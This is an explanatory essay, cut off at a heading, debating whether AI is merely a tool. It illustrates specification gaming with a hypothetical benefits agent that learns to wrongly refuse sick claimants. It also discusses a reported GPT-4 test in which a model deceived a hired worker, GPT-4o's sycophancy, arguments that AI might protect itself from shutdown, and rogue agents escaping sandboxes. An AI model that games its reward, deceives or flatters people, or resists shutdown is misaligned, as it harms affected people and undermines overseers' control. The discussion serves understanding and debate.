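# Is AI Only a Tool? Values, Unintended Goals and the Danger of Delegating Authority

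## What the argument claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work once thought to need a human mind, such as answering questions, writing programs or judging an application. Many people regard it as only a tool. They say it has no values of its own and that its harms trace back to the people who build, deploy and rely on it. Opponents reply that an advanced system can pursue goals nobody intended, whether or not it feels or understands anything, so well-meaning people could still end up with a dangerous machine. The two sides tend to favour different remedies. If AI is only a tool, the main job is to settle which decisions people may hand to it, but someone also has to find out what it has learned to pursue if the opponents are right.

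The idea is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical computing engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated her remark as an objection to the possibility of thinking machines. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, gave Fortune magazine's readers much the same reassurance, that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it".

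### The three steps

Today's version of the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI has no values or conscience of its own.
2. It therefore does only what people make it do.
3. Harm from AI therefore comes from human choices, above all the choice to give it authority.

Nearly all of this argument appears in The National CIO Review's *The Real Crisis Isn't AI, It's Us*, an opinion piece for technology managers. It likens AI to fire and electricity, says it has no "moral compass" and blames its makers, its users and the society around them. Other writers defend only part of the argument. In an interview with Texas A&M University (2025), the philosopher Martin Peterson argued for something close to step 1: AI can produce the same decisions as a person, but it cannot be a moral agent, because a moral agent understands right and wrong and is accountable for its actions. The Catholic Church, which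 addressed AI in a 2026 papal encyclical, also holds that AI cannot be a moral agent. Hochman's *AI may not take over the world* (2026) concerns step 3. It argues that the likelier danger is that people will gradually give up privacy, freedom and judgement because AI's answers keep looking better than their own.

Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, accepted the argument's starting premise and its conclusion in an article of July 2023. Thierry wrote that a system without emotion, empathy or a moral compass would be "the perfect psychopath", and that its power to kill on a large scale "depends in large part on humans deciding to give it executive control". But the article's main example is hard to reconcile with step 2. Someone asks a powerful AI to resolve the climate crisis, and it starts by reducing the human population, since people cause the pollution. Thierry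 treats the lack of a conscience as the reason the system might do something nobody wanted or asked for, which is close to the opposite of what step 2 infers from that lack.

### The missing premise

Step 2 does not follow from step 1. A virus has no values or conscience, yet it does not do what people make it do. A defender may answer that people build AI, whereas nobody built the virus. But people also build footbridges, which can sway dangerously under a crowd even though no engineer wanted or expected them to.

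To get from step 1 to step 2, the argument must assume that everything an AI system does comes either from values of its own or from something people chose to put into it. This report calls that assumption the design premise. Since step 1 rules out the system's own values, the premise leaves only human choice. Step 2 doesn't follow without the premise, because a system might acquire tendencies during its development that are neither values of its own nor anything people chose.

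Step 2 does not need the premise if "make" is read loosely, since people made the system and so, in a sense, made it do whatever it does. On that reading, step 2 is true but largely uninformative, and it is just as true of the footbridge. It may show that the builders owe compensation, but it does not show that anyone using the system sensibly would have been safe. The tool view depends on that further claim if its advice is mainly about sensible use.

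Part of step 3 can hold without step 2. A system that nobody connects to anything and nobody listens to will do little damage, whatever its tendencies, so authority matters on either view. But without step 2, it is doubtful that authority matters "above all".

### How often people argue this way

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) maps the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme that has hosted many prominent AI researchers and executives. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI and broke it into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and the premises behind it. A third model compared their results and settled on a final version. The models also added unstated premises that a conclusion required; in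 the first version of the study, about 96% of chains had at least one. The revised study has 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Truong and colleagues label one of the optimistic arguments on existential risk "Risk is human misuse, not autonomous AI agency", and count eight chains of it from eight speakers. The first step is that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, the second is that the harms come from human decisions that AI enables or amplifies, and the conclusion is that the danger to civilisation originates with misuse. This has the same structure as the three-step argument, but with misuse in place of authority.

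The study divides the optimists' reasoning into 38 lines of argument, and only one has more than this argument's eight chains. That line, with ten, is the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The most common pessimistic line, that a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, has 14 chains from 12 speakers. The speakers are guests on a single podcast, most of them men and many of them academics or technology executives, and the count leaves out arguments about lesser harms. The count is decent evidence that the argument is standard among prominent speakers, but not evidence of how many ordinary people accept it.

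The study also helps locate the disagreement. The models paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the earliest premise on which they disagreed. In the revised version, that premise was about cause and effect in 40% of the pairs, compared with the 29% that the overall mix of premises would predict. It was a value judgement in 11%, compared with a predicted 17%. In the first version, Truong and colleagues traced the disputes over existential risk to a recurring tension between "design" and "emergence". One side treats AI as an artefact that people can shape, while the other treats it as the product of a process whose results its designers cannot anticipate. These positions are very nearly the design premise and its denial. Truong and colleagues doubt that evidence can do much to settle whether the risk lies in misuse or in advanced AI itself. This seems too gloomy, at least on the narrower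 question of whether a particular system has tendencies nobody chose, since researchers can test for those.

### Three senses of "having a value"

Whether step 1 is true depends on what it takes to have a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out philosophers' theories of desire, which offer several answers. Desire and value are not quite the same thing, but the theories disagree on the points that matter here.

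The first sense is feeling. On a pleasure-based theory, wanting tea means being disposed to enjoy the prospect of tea and to dislike its absence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) denies that AI has such feelings. At the systems level, it argues that an AI has implicit values, in that it prefers some reactions to others, but that nothing is at stake for it because a prompt, the text a user types in, can neither support nor threaten its existence. The AI therefore experiences nothing as good or bad.

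In the endorsement sense, a person values something by judging that it is good or that there is reason to pursue it, even if the feeling is absent. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) sets a comparable standard for machines. Values must be stable constraints on how an agent represents reasons and consequences, so an instruction that disappears when someone changes the prompt does not qualify. These values may come from outside the agent, as children's values do, and the agent does not have to be conscious.

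The remaining sense is disposition, a stable tendency to act toward something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the most widely held theory of desire. In its better version, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The condition about belief excludes mere tics. Without it, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. A similar condition distinguishes a program that keeps repeating a spelling mistake, which is only a fault, from one that finds a new route to the same result each time someone blocks the old one. The second program has something more like a goal, even if one hesitates to speak of its "beliefs". Rats also seem to have desires, such as wanting to get away from cats, without judging anything to be good.

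Another theory of desire fits AI less closely than it first appears to. On this theory, a creature desires whatever it represents in a way that drives its own learning from reward, so even something that could neither move nor feel could have desires. Developers do train AI by reward, but the reward usually comes from software outside the model.

Step 1 is most plausible if "value" means feeling, debatable if it means endorsement, and weakest if it means disposition. But harm requires only a disposition. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. Someone who argues that an AI has no unwanted goals because it has no feelings has changed the meaning of "value" partway through the argument.

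### How training produces a disposition

A language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. In the first stage of training, the program processes a huge amount of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word, or fragment of a word, and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of words.

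This produces a program that continues text well but is not yet much of an assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. People or another model compare pairs of answers, and a scoring program learns to predict which answer they will pick. Training then moves the model toward answers with high scores. Where a task has a checkable result, as in programming, the reward can come from a test that the answer passes or fails. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report found in February 2026 that improvements were coming increasingly from post-training.

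In 1964 Burck noticed that people often cannot say how they classify things because the basis is too complex to spell out, but that a programmer who wanted a machine to do the same had to spell it out anyway. Training removed that requirement. Burck's reassurance is still literally true, since a model's output follows from its program, its data and the input it receives. But nobody has read all the data or written the model's billions of numbers, so an output can follow from them without anybody having chosen it. Developers do have a good deal of choice, as the tool view can fairly point out, because they choose the texts, the scoring and when to stop training. But a model can learn habits that score well without anybody having chosen those habits.

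A model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent, which can carry out a series of actions with little step-by-step direction, by surrounding it with software that acts on what it writes. When the model writes a request to search a database or send a letter, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there until the task is done.

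### Authority and capability

A system's capability is what it can do, while its authority is what people permit it to do. Bangor University's Thierry illustrates the difference with a home conservatory. An AI can already guide someone through building one. In future it might manage the project, choosing the contractors and paying them from the owner's budget. The AI could have the same knowledge of conservatories in both cases.

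Sienicki and Sienicki note that fairly limited systems can also be hard to control when people deploy them widely enough or connect them to decisions with serious consequences. A mediocre program that can stop pensions is more worrying than a brilliant chess program.

A system may have access to do things it does not have permission to do. An office may have a rule that its system only recommends, while the system's account can alter the payment records. On the tool view, this is untidy but not alarming, because the system will not alter anything unless someone makes it. Anyone who rejects the design premise has to ask what, other than the rule, stops the system from altering the records.

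### A wrongful refusal

Suppose a government office uses an AI agent to decide claims for disability benefit. The agent reads each file and sends out the decision without a caseworker looking at it first. The agent refuses a claimant who meets every condition.

If the office had told the system to refuse any claim with a missing page to save money, both sides would agree that the office was to blame.

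Suppose that nobody wanted wrongful refusals. In training, the developers rewarded the system for decisions that no appeal overturned, which seemed a reasonable sign that they were correct. But people who are very ill or who live alone seldom appeal. Refusing them therefore seldom lowered the system's score, so training produced a tendency to refuse files that looked like theirs. Researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming.

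People who hold the tool view blame the developers for a careless measure, but they put more blame on the officials who let a machine turn down sick people without checking its decisions. Their remedy is to take the authority back. Those on the other side can agree that the officials were rash, and they need not hold the machine morally guilty. They attribute the refusals to a learned tendency that no one chose or noticed. If a caseworker takes back the decision, the system will still recommend refusing the same people, and a tired caseworker will sign the letters. They would therefore want to find and remove the tendency even if a person makes the final decision.

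A defender of the tool view can reply that this is ordinary negligence, because competent developers would have seen the flaw in the measure. That is probably right in this example, since the flaw is fairly obvious once described. The reply would be much weaker if every competent person who checked the measure had thought it sound, and the tendency had appeared only after the office handed over the decisions.

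## The case that AI has no values of its own

The AI agent in the benefits office refuses a sick claimant without malice or regret. Many philosophers and scientists think this indifference marks a deep difference between people and machines, or at least today's machines. Their reasons vary, and some support much more of the tool view than others.

### Nothing is at stake for a machine

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the problem with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn", a line that *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* applies to today's systems. The argument is that an animal has to find food and avoid injury or it will die, so some events are good for it and others are bad. It registers the difference through hunger, pain and fear. Human values are more elaborate, but they still belong to creatures who can be hurt, lose their friends and die. If somebody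 cuts the power to a language model halfway through a sentence, nothing has gone badly for the model. It can produce a moving paragraph about honesty even though honesty doesn't matter to it.

The philosopher Alva Noë similarly says that computers "don't have concerns of their own". Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, a debate between Luka Zurkic and Andreas Matthias, quotes his description of the human animal as "a creature of disturbance". Without disturbance, Noë says, there would be no goals, tasks or care.

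Matthias, who takes the other side, asked a chatbot how bright red bedroom walls would affect sleep. It gave a sensible answer about stimulation and heart rate, and Matthias concludes that a model can learn what bodies are like from what people have written about them. That may be right, but a good description is poor evidence that anything matters to whoever or whatever produced it, since someone born unable to feel pain can also learn to describe pain well. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) makes the stronger claim that caring and taking responsibility are conditions of understanding anything. The tool view doesn't depend on that claim, because a machine might understand a great deal and still not care.

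Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, made the same point using promises. *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019) describes a challenge to students at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract for itself rather than for an owner. The main obstacle is that nobody could punish the robot for breaking its word, which is a harder problem than getting it to understand the clauses. Locking it up would barely inconvenience it unless someone had first given it a wanderlust it could not switch off. Dismantling it would not kill it, because its owner could restore the software from a copy. Dennett asks what would become of human morality if people could make weekly backups of themselves, so that someone could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and be back on Sunday with no memory of it.

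Some people reject the factual premise. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and had feelings. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* says that few people took him very seriously, but that David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of consciousness, thinks conscious machines may be possible. Dennett also thought they were possible in principle, and advised against building them.

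Even if the premise is true of today's systems, it concerns their feelings, not their dispositions, and is not very reassuring. The threat of punishment restrains people because they have something to lose, but it would not restrain a machine that had acquired a harmful tendency and had nothing to lose. Epoché Magazine (2023) uses Haugeland's line to argue that nobody should trust software with life-and-death decisions, since it cannot grasp that energy, resources and lives run out. The tool view gives the same advice about authority, but the magazine's reason is that an indifferent machine is dangerous.

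### Borrowed purposes

When a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, the purpose belongs to the person who set it, even if we say the thermostat "wants" the room warm. Goddu, Noë and Thompson take this view of language models in *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to two researchers who had credited the models with a kind of knowledge. They object to describing models as agents at all, and call them "tools, not agents". People build models to serve human interests, so on this view a model, like a map, has no wants of its own.

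Some philosophers of language also support this view. John Searle used his Chinese room argument, which the interviewer summarises in Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, to claim that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough to give them meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them. If so, a reader who sees "I want to help you" supplies all of the meaning. Few people will go that far, but it is hard to deny that such sentences alone are weak evidence about the model, because it learned to write them from people who were describing themselves.

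Stories about scheming machines often overlook who gave the machine its goal. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots off websites, so it hired a human worker to do it and claimed to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) checks the transcripts and calls the story "wildly misleading". Even in Harari's version, people had set the task. But people can set a goal without choosing the means, so the strength of this example depends largely on how much of the plan the testers supplied.

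The computer scientist Joanna Bryson states the argument most fully in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). Bryson argues that people determine a robot's goals directly, or indirectly by specifying its intelligence, or more indirectly still by specifying how it acquires that intelligence. However indirect the route, Bryson says, robots would not exist without deliberate human decisions to create them. That is true, but something people deliberately build can still behave in ways they did not intend, as a footbridge does when it sways. Bryson also says that "we choose those motivations and design the decision-making system". This was a fair description of a robot whose engineers wrote its motivations by hand. For a model that gets its tendencies from training, the claim depends on the design premise.

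Matthias accepts for the sake of argument that a machine has only borrowed purposes, but denies that this makes it safe. Soldiers in an invading army don't need a personal wish to attack anyone, because they follow orders. If robots become dangerous, Matthias expects it to be because they will obey a dictator without limit. Someone who thinks AI is only a tool can easily accept this. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener feared that machines "helpless by themselves" would let one group of people increase its control over everyone else, and Dennett quotes the passage with approval.

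### Missing drives

In 2019, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a different argument in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. In their view, intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but does not supply the goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favoured those that survived and bred. AI never went through that process, so it did not need a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set for it. They argue that people expect a very intelligent machine to want power because intelligence and the pursuit of dominance went together in human evolution.

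Zador and LeCun cite other animals as evidence that the pursuit of dominance may have more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book, that fear of a robot uprising confuses intelligence with motivation. He notes that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle. An earlier version of the argument appears in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), where Pinker accuses pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that a designed system could just as well be entirely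 selfless.

Pinker's argument refutes the idea that a machine will want power merely because it is intelligent. But training, like natural selection, can produce tendencies nobody designed. It keeps whatever scores well, and much of the data is text by people, who fear death and compete for status. And if goals are separate from intelligence, as Pinker argues, a brilliant system may have a bad goal as easily as a good one. Many of those who worry about AI start from the same premise, which they call the orthogonality thesis. They add that staying in operation helps with almost any task, so a machine could have a reason to protect itself without an instinct to do so.

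Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* replies that this still treats machines too much like organisms, because "properly designed" systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. The word "properly" matters because the dispute is over systems that did not turn out as their designers hoped. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, Cashmore (2026) agrees that machines lack human drives. But simple organisms survive without consciously wanting to, and Cashmore thinks a system that altered its own code to compete for resources could similarly develop a tendency toward self-preservation.

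Pinker's second argument is against stories in which a machine follows an order too literally, such as flooding a town when told to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting. They require engineers who can build an all-powerful machine but are foolish enough to give it control of the world untested, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what people meant. Pinker says that understanding a speaker's intention is part of intelligence, and later chatbots have largely borne this out. They understand, for example, that "kill the light" means to turn it off. But a machine can know what people want without being disposed to do it, as Pinker's own distinction between beliefs and desires implies. A confidence trickster, for instance, also understands what the victim wants.

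LeCun remains unworried, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in October 2026 in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where developers test them. In Seoul later that month, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. According to 박 (2026), in the Korean-language report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that current systems are not clever enough to control humanity, that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper standards AI is safer to develop than jet aircraft. These claims may be correct, but they are about engineering and the limits of present systems, and no longer rest on AI's lack of instincts. Someone also has to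 check whether the tuning worked.

### Keeping the blame on people

The title of Bryson's chapter is harsher than its thesis. By "slaves" Bryson means servants that people own, and a robot can be a servant without being a person. The chapter is mostly about what goes wrong when people treat a machine as a person. Ordinarily the operator is responsible for damage done with a tool, or the manufacturer if the tool was faulty. If a robot can take the blame, both can avoid responsibility. Bryson compares this to blaming a few "bad apples" among the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, when the chain of command had created the conditions they worked in. Nobody expects moral agency of a cash machine or a dishwasher, and Bryson sees no technical reason to expect it of a gun that can drive itself.

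Bryson's more everyday example is an unstaffed railway station. It works well until a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved wages, but it has also lowered the standard of service it is accountable for, from what a reasonable employee could do to what a machine can do, and it decides how much to spend on the machine.

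Dennett shared the concern, writing that "we're making tools, not colleagues" and that the great danger is failing to appreciate the difference. He argued that people should condemn humanlike touches in software as false advertising, and that operators of powerful systems should need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do. To get one, they would have to spot the system's gaps and weaknesses in a sort of reversed Turing test. He also wanted heavy penalties for manufacturers who "overlook" flaws, and hoped that insurers would push them to search hard for flaws before anyone got hurt.

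This is probably the most useful of the arguments, and it depends least on any theory of mind. A dog has wants of its own, yet its owner may still have to pay when it bites someone. Similarly, a company could be responsible for an AI system whose goals nobody at the company intended. So a reader can agree with Bryson about blame and still reject step 1. Cases in which nobody could have foreseen the harm, known as responsibility gaps, are harder.

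Bryson and Dennett are also partly describing what people ought to build. Bryson says in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that societies decide the moral status of AI rather than discover it, and concludes that people are obliged not to build machines to which they would have obligations. Dennett thought it important to keep AI from becoming an agent and said this "will take some doing". Even a good argument for building machines without goals of their own doesn't show that companies have built them.

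### Neutral instrument or carrier of values

One of the best-known statements of the tool view comes from Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that helped bring about modern AI. In a 2024 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, titled *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, Li said that tools "don't have independent values" and that "their values are human values". Her words can be read in two quite different ways.

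One claim behind this case is that AI is a neutral instrument. A hammer contains no values, so the only values involved are those of the person holding it. Li came close to this on PBS (2025), saying that no technology will do good or bad by itself and that people can use it in both ways. The other claim is that AI carries its makers' values. Li's remark in the 2024 interview that "computers embody our values" fits this one better.

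Both versions deny that AI has values of its own, but they lead to different advice. If AI is neutral, a decent and careful user has little to fear from it, and the main question is who gets to use it. If it carries its makers' values, a decent user may spread those values without ever having examined them, so somebody should examine the makers too. Li wants responsible developers as well as responsible governance, which fits the second version. According to Zhao (2025), Li still held in December 2025 that AI is and will remain a tool, with the steering wheel in human hands. Li may not have meant this, but the image also fits the second version, because a driver relies on brakes that someone else designed.

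The view that technology is neutral had critics long before chatbots. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a technical design can settle a political question. His most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which supposedly kept buses, and so poor and Black New Yorkers, away from a public beach. Scholars have since disputed whether the planner, Robert Moses, intended this.

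Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester is a better example for AI. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which was expensive and paid for itself only on large farms. By Winner's figures, California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and the industry had lost some 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Winner did not think anybody had plotted this. The harvester favoured large growers regardless of who drove it or how the driver felt about small ones. This counts against neutrality, but it also counts against the second version, because a machine's effects can favour one group without matching any value its makers meant to build in.

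### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV rejects the claim that AI is neutral but also denies that it is a moral subject. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is a formal letter of Catholic teaching on "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. It follows a Vatican note of January 2025, *Antiqua et Nova*. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* explains that the note held that intelligence in its fullest sense includes a moral and spiritual openness to truth, and that no algorithm can replace human discernment.

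Leo denies in paragraph 99 that AI has a conscience, and in paragraph 104 that it is neutral. These claims are consistent, because a system can favour one idea of a good life in millions of answers without judging that idea to be good. The lack of a conscience therefore doesn't mean that only the user needs watching. It may even make matters worse, because the system would not develop the doubts that a civil servant might have after applying someone else's morality all day.

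In paragraph 107, Leo says that alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match what people intend or value, is not enough if a few people choose the morality. The objection would apply even to a model that always followed its company's principles, because the company's staff would have decided, for a vast number of users, how to weigh frankness against kindness or loyalty against fairness, and the users would have had no say.

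The company might answer that somebody has to choose, since a model without guidance would still pick up leanings from its training text. That is a good reason to choose something, but it does not settle who should choose. Martin Peterson, a philosopher interviewed by Texas A&M University, says developers cannot get AI to do what they want unless they can clearly define words such as "fairness" and "safety". He is working on a scorecard to compare how well different systems match moral values. It might show which system comes closer to a given morality, but people would still have to agree on the morality.

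Leo's objection in paragraph 107 is strongest when alignment succeeds. Opponents of the tool view worry mainly about what happens when it fails.

### How companies write values down

Some companies now publish the moral principles they have chosen for their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. The 2023 version was a list of principles, some taken from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In Anthropic's method, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a later scoring stage, a model also uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, which replaces much of the rating that people would otherwise do.

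In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which explains the reasons for its guidance and expresses the hope that Claude will come to hold the values as its own. This is in tension with step 1, because one of the leading developers is trying to produce something like values in the endorsement sense, whether or not it can succeed.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a frequently revised document that ranges from firm safety rules, such as avoiding extremist content, to matters of character, such as empathy and "rational optimism". The Model Spec also puts OpenAI's own rules before those of a business that builds a product on the model, and the business's rules before the user's. A model that followed the document perfectly would therefore sometimes refuse the user, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as the user's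 neutral instrument.

A developer can write down a value without instilling it in the model. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This went against OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI attributed the problem to how it had weighted different feedback signals in training, so its own choices had caused flattery it did not intend.

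### What SpecEval measured

Ahmed and colleagues tested how closely models follow their makers' documents. They took 118 statements from three companies' documents, one of them a set of rules that Google researchers wrote for a chatbot called Sparrow. For each statement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 invented test situations and wrote questions based on them. In a test of "rational optimism", for example, a student who has failed an exam asks for encouragement. The researchers kept 20 questions per statement, chosen to draw a mix of good and bad answers, and put them to 16 models from six developers. Models then judged whether each answer complied with the statement, sometimes judging their own answers.

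The main measure was how often a company's model followed the company's document, as graded by the company's own model, so the test ought to be easy to pass.

| Company | Document | Statements | Questions | Answers judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitution (2023) | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | Sparrow rules | 23 | 460 | 64% |

The researchers looked for questions that would produce some failures, so these figures do not mean that Claude ignored its constitution in nearly one conversation in five. Ordinary use might go considerably better. Some of the answers marked as failures were also good ones. Under one statement in the Model Spec, a model that notices imminent danger should give a disclaimer and generic advice. When models explained how to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation, the judges marked them down for being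 too specific, although resuscitation might have saved the person. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the statement and the judges' literal reading of it.

It is also unclear how much the documents affected the scores. OpenAI wants refusals to be about a sentence long and free of preaching. GPT-4.1 usually did this, while Anthropic's models tended to refuse at length and with some moralising. Yet Anthropic's models complied more with OpenAI's document as a whole, though Anthropic presumably had not trained them to follow it. Much of what these companies ask for is ordinary good conduct, which a model could learn in other ways.

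The models in the study are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But "its makers' values" can still mean either the values a company publishes or the ones it rewards in training, and a model may not reliably show either. Someone who holds the second version of the tool view has to say which values they mean, and then measure whether the model shows them.

### From the developer to the user

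Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe how a model's values might reach its users through what they call "implicit value transmission". Someone asks a chatbot about a job offer or a moral dilemma, takes the reply as neutral information and acts on it. The reply contains assumptions about what makes a good job or a decent person, and the user adopts them without noticing. If they are right, the claim that AI is a neutral tool is false, and believing it makes people less likely to question the answers they get.

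They trace a model's values to "training processes and corporate design decisions". Only the design decisions clearly reflect the makers' values. The training text may give a model a leaning that nobody at the company shares.

There is evidence for each step. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies that found consistent political and cultural leanings in widely used models, and controlled trials in which models were at least as persuasive as people in shifting others' stated positions. They concede that the evidence that people hand decisions to AI is uneven, since most studies measure willingness or self-reported use and don't observe people relying on an answer. So it is plausible that models are changing a population's values, but nobody has yet shown it.

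This possibility is serious because a handful of developers supply advice to a very large number of people, whereas an opinionated friend influences only a few. The effect might resemble one seen in experiments on creative work, where people who use AI often produce better or more original work individually, but their work becomes more alike. The influence may also become hard to trace, because future models will learn from text by people whom today's models have influenced. Filtering out machine-written text will not solve this, since the influence will also be present in what people write themselves. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not regard the outcome as inevitable. They point out that AI can also show people alternatives they would never have considered, and that varied prompts and culturally diverse models may weaken the effect.

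### Agency without a mind

Most of these arguments assume that a moral agent must have a mind. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders denied this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They held that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to record. At a given level, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules that govern those changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no feelings, intentions or understanding.

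Floridi and Sanders separated accountability from responsibility. On their account, a system can be accountable without deserving blame, meaning that it is the source of a harm and the right thing to modify, disconnect or delete. An investigator could therefore treat the agent in the benefits office as the source of the wrongful refusals without first deciding whether it has a mind or which official was at fault.

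Replying in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson agreed that computer systems are not neutral, because their designers' intentions are part of them. But she argued that a system has no intention to act of its own, so anyone judging what it does should consider the designer, the system and the user together. Bryson says more bluntly that calling a robot a moral agent is both false and "an abrogation of our own responsibility". There is good reason for this suspicion, because people choose the level of abstraction at which they describe a machine. A description of only the machine's behaviour leaves out the company that built it, and the company may benefit from that omission.

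Much of this dispute is about the word "moral". If a moral agent must understand right and wrong, then Floridi and Sanders's agents do not qualify, so they do not count against the tool view on that point. But their idea of accountability still applies under this definition, because a mindless system can be the thing that needs correcting, even if its makers meant well.

### The intentional stance

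Dennett's own earlier work fits awkwardly with the view that machines want nothing. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. One could predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its circuits, which would take far too long, or from its design, which is hard without reading the code. It is more practical to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and then to look for the best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in detail this way really does have beliefs and desires, with no further inner fact to discover, so by his standard a chess program wants to win.

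Dennett wrote in 2019 that AI systems are not agents at all because they cannot be "moved by reasons" that someone presents to them. A chess program may want to win, but nobody can persuade it to let a child win for once, and it cannot ask itself whether winning is worthwhile. Dennett did add "(yet)" to the claim that machines could not reflect on their own goals. Today's chatbots change their answers when users argue with them, so the line between agents and other systems is harder to draw than it was, though it is unclear whether chatbots respond to the reason or only to text that resembles one.

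Bryson reads Dennett (1987) as recommending that people grant the rights of agency to anything that seems to act intentionally, because trivialising a being that can feel would be a worse mistake. Bryson replies that this generosity also does harm, because people will give machines time and affection they might have given each other, and companies will shift blame onto their products. This is a reasonable objection to giving machines rights, but not to using the intentional stance to predict what a machine will do.

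More seriously, the stance may mislead people about language models in particular. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that if humans gave the replies these models give, everyone would assume that they wanted to cooperate and believed what they said. A model has learned from the writing of people who did want to cooperate, so the same assumption will often predict its replies correctly in ordinary conversation but may fail in unusual situations. Dennett also warned that the urge to attribute humanlike thought is "almost overpoweringly strong".

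A few successful predictions are not enough to show what an AI is pursuing. Suppose an official thinks that the benefits agent is "trying" to avoid decisions that an appeal might overturn. The official should then be able to predict whom the agent will refuse in a town with a free legal advice service, where even very ill people appeal. If the agent starts approving very ill people there, the official has learned something about what it pursues without assuming that it feels anything.

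## The case that the danger lies in the authority people grant

An official who could predict every decision the benefits agent makes might still have a reason not to let it decide. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should keep some decisions away from computers even if computers could make them.

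### Weizenbaum's limit

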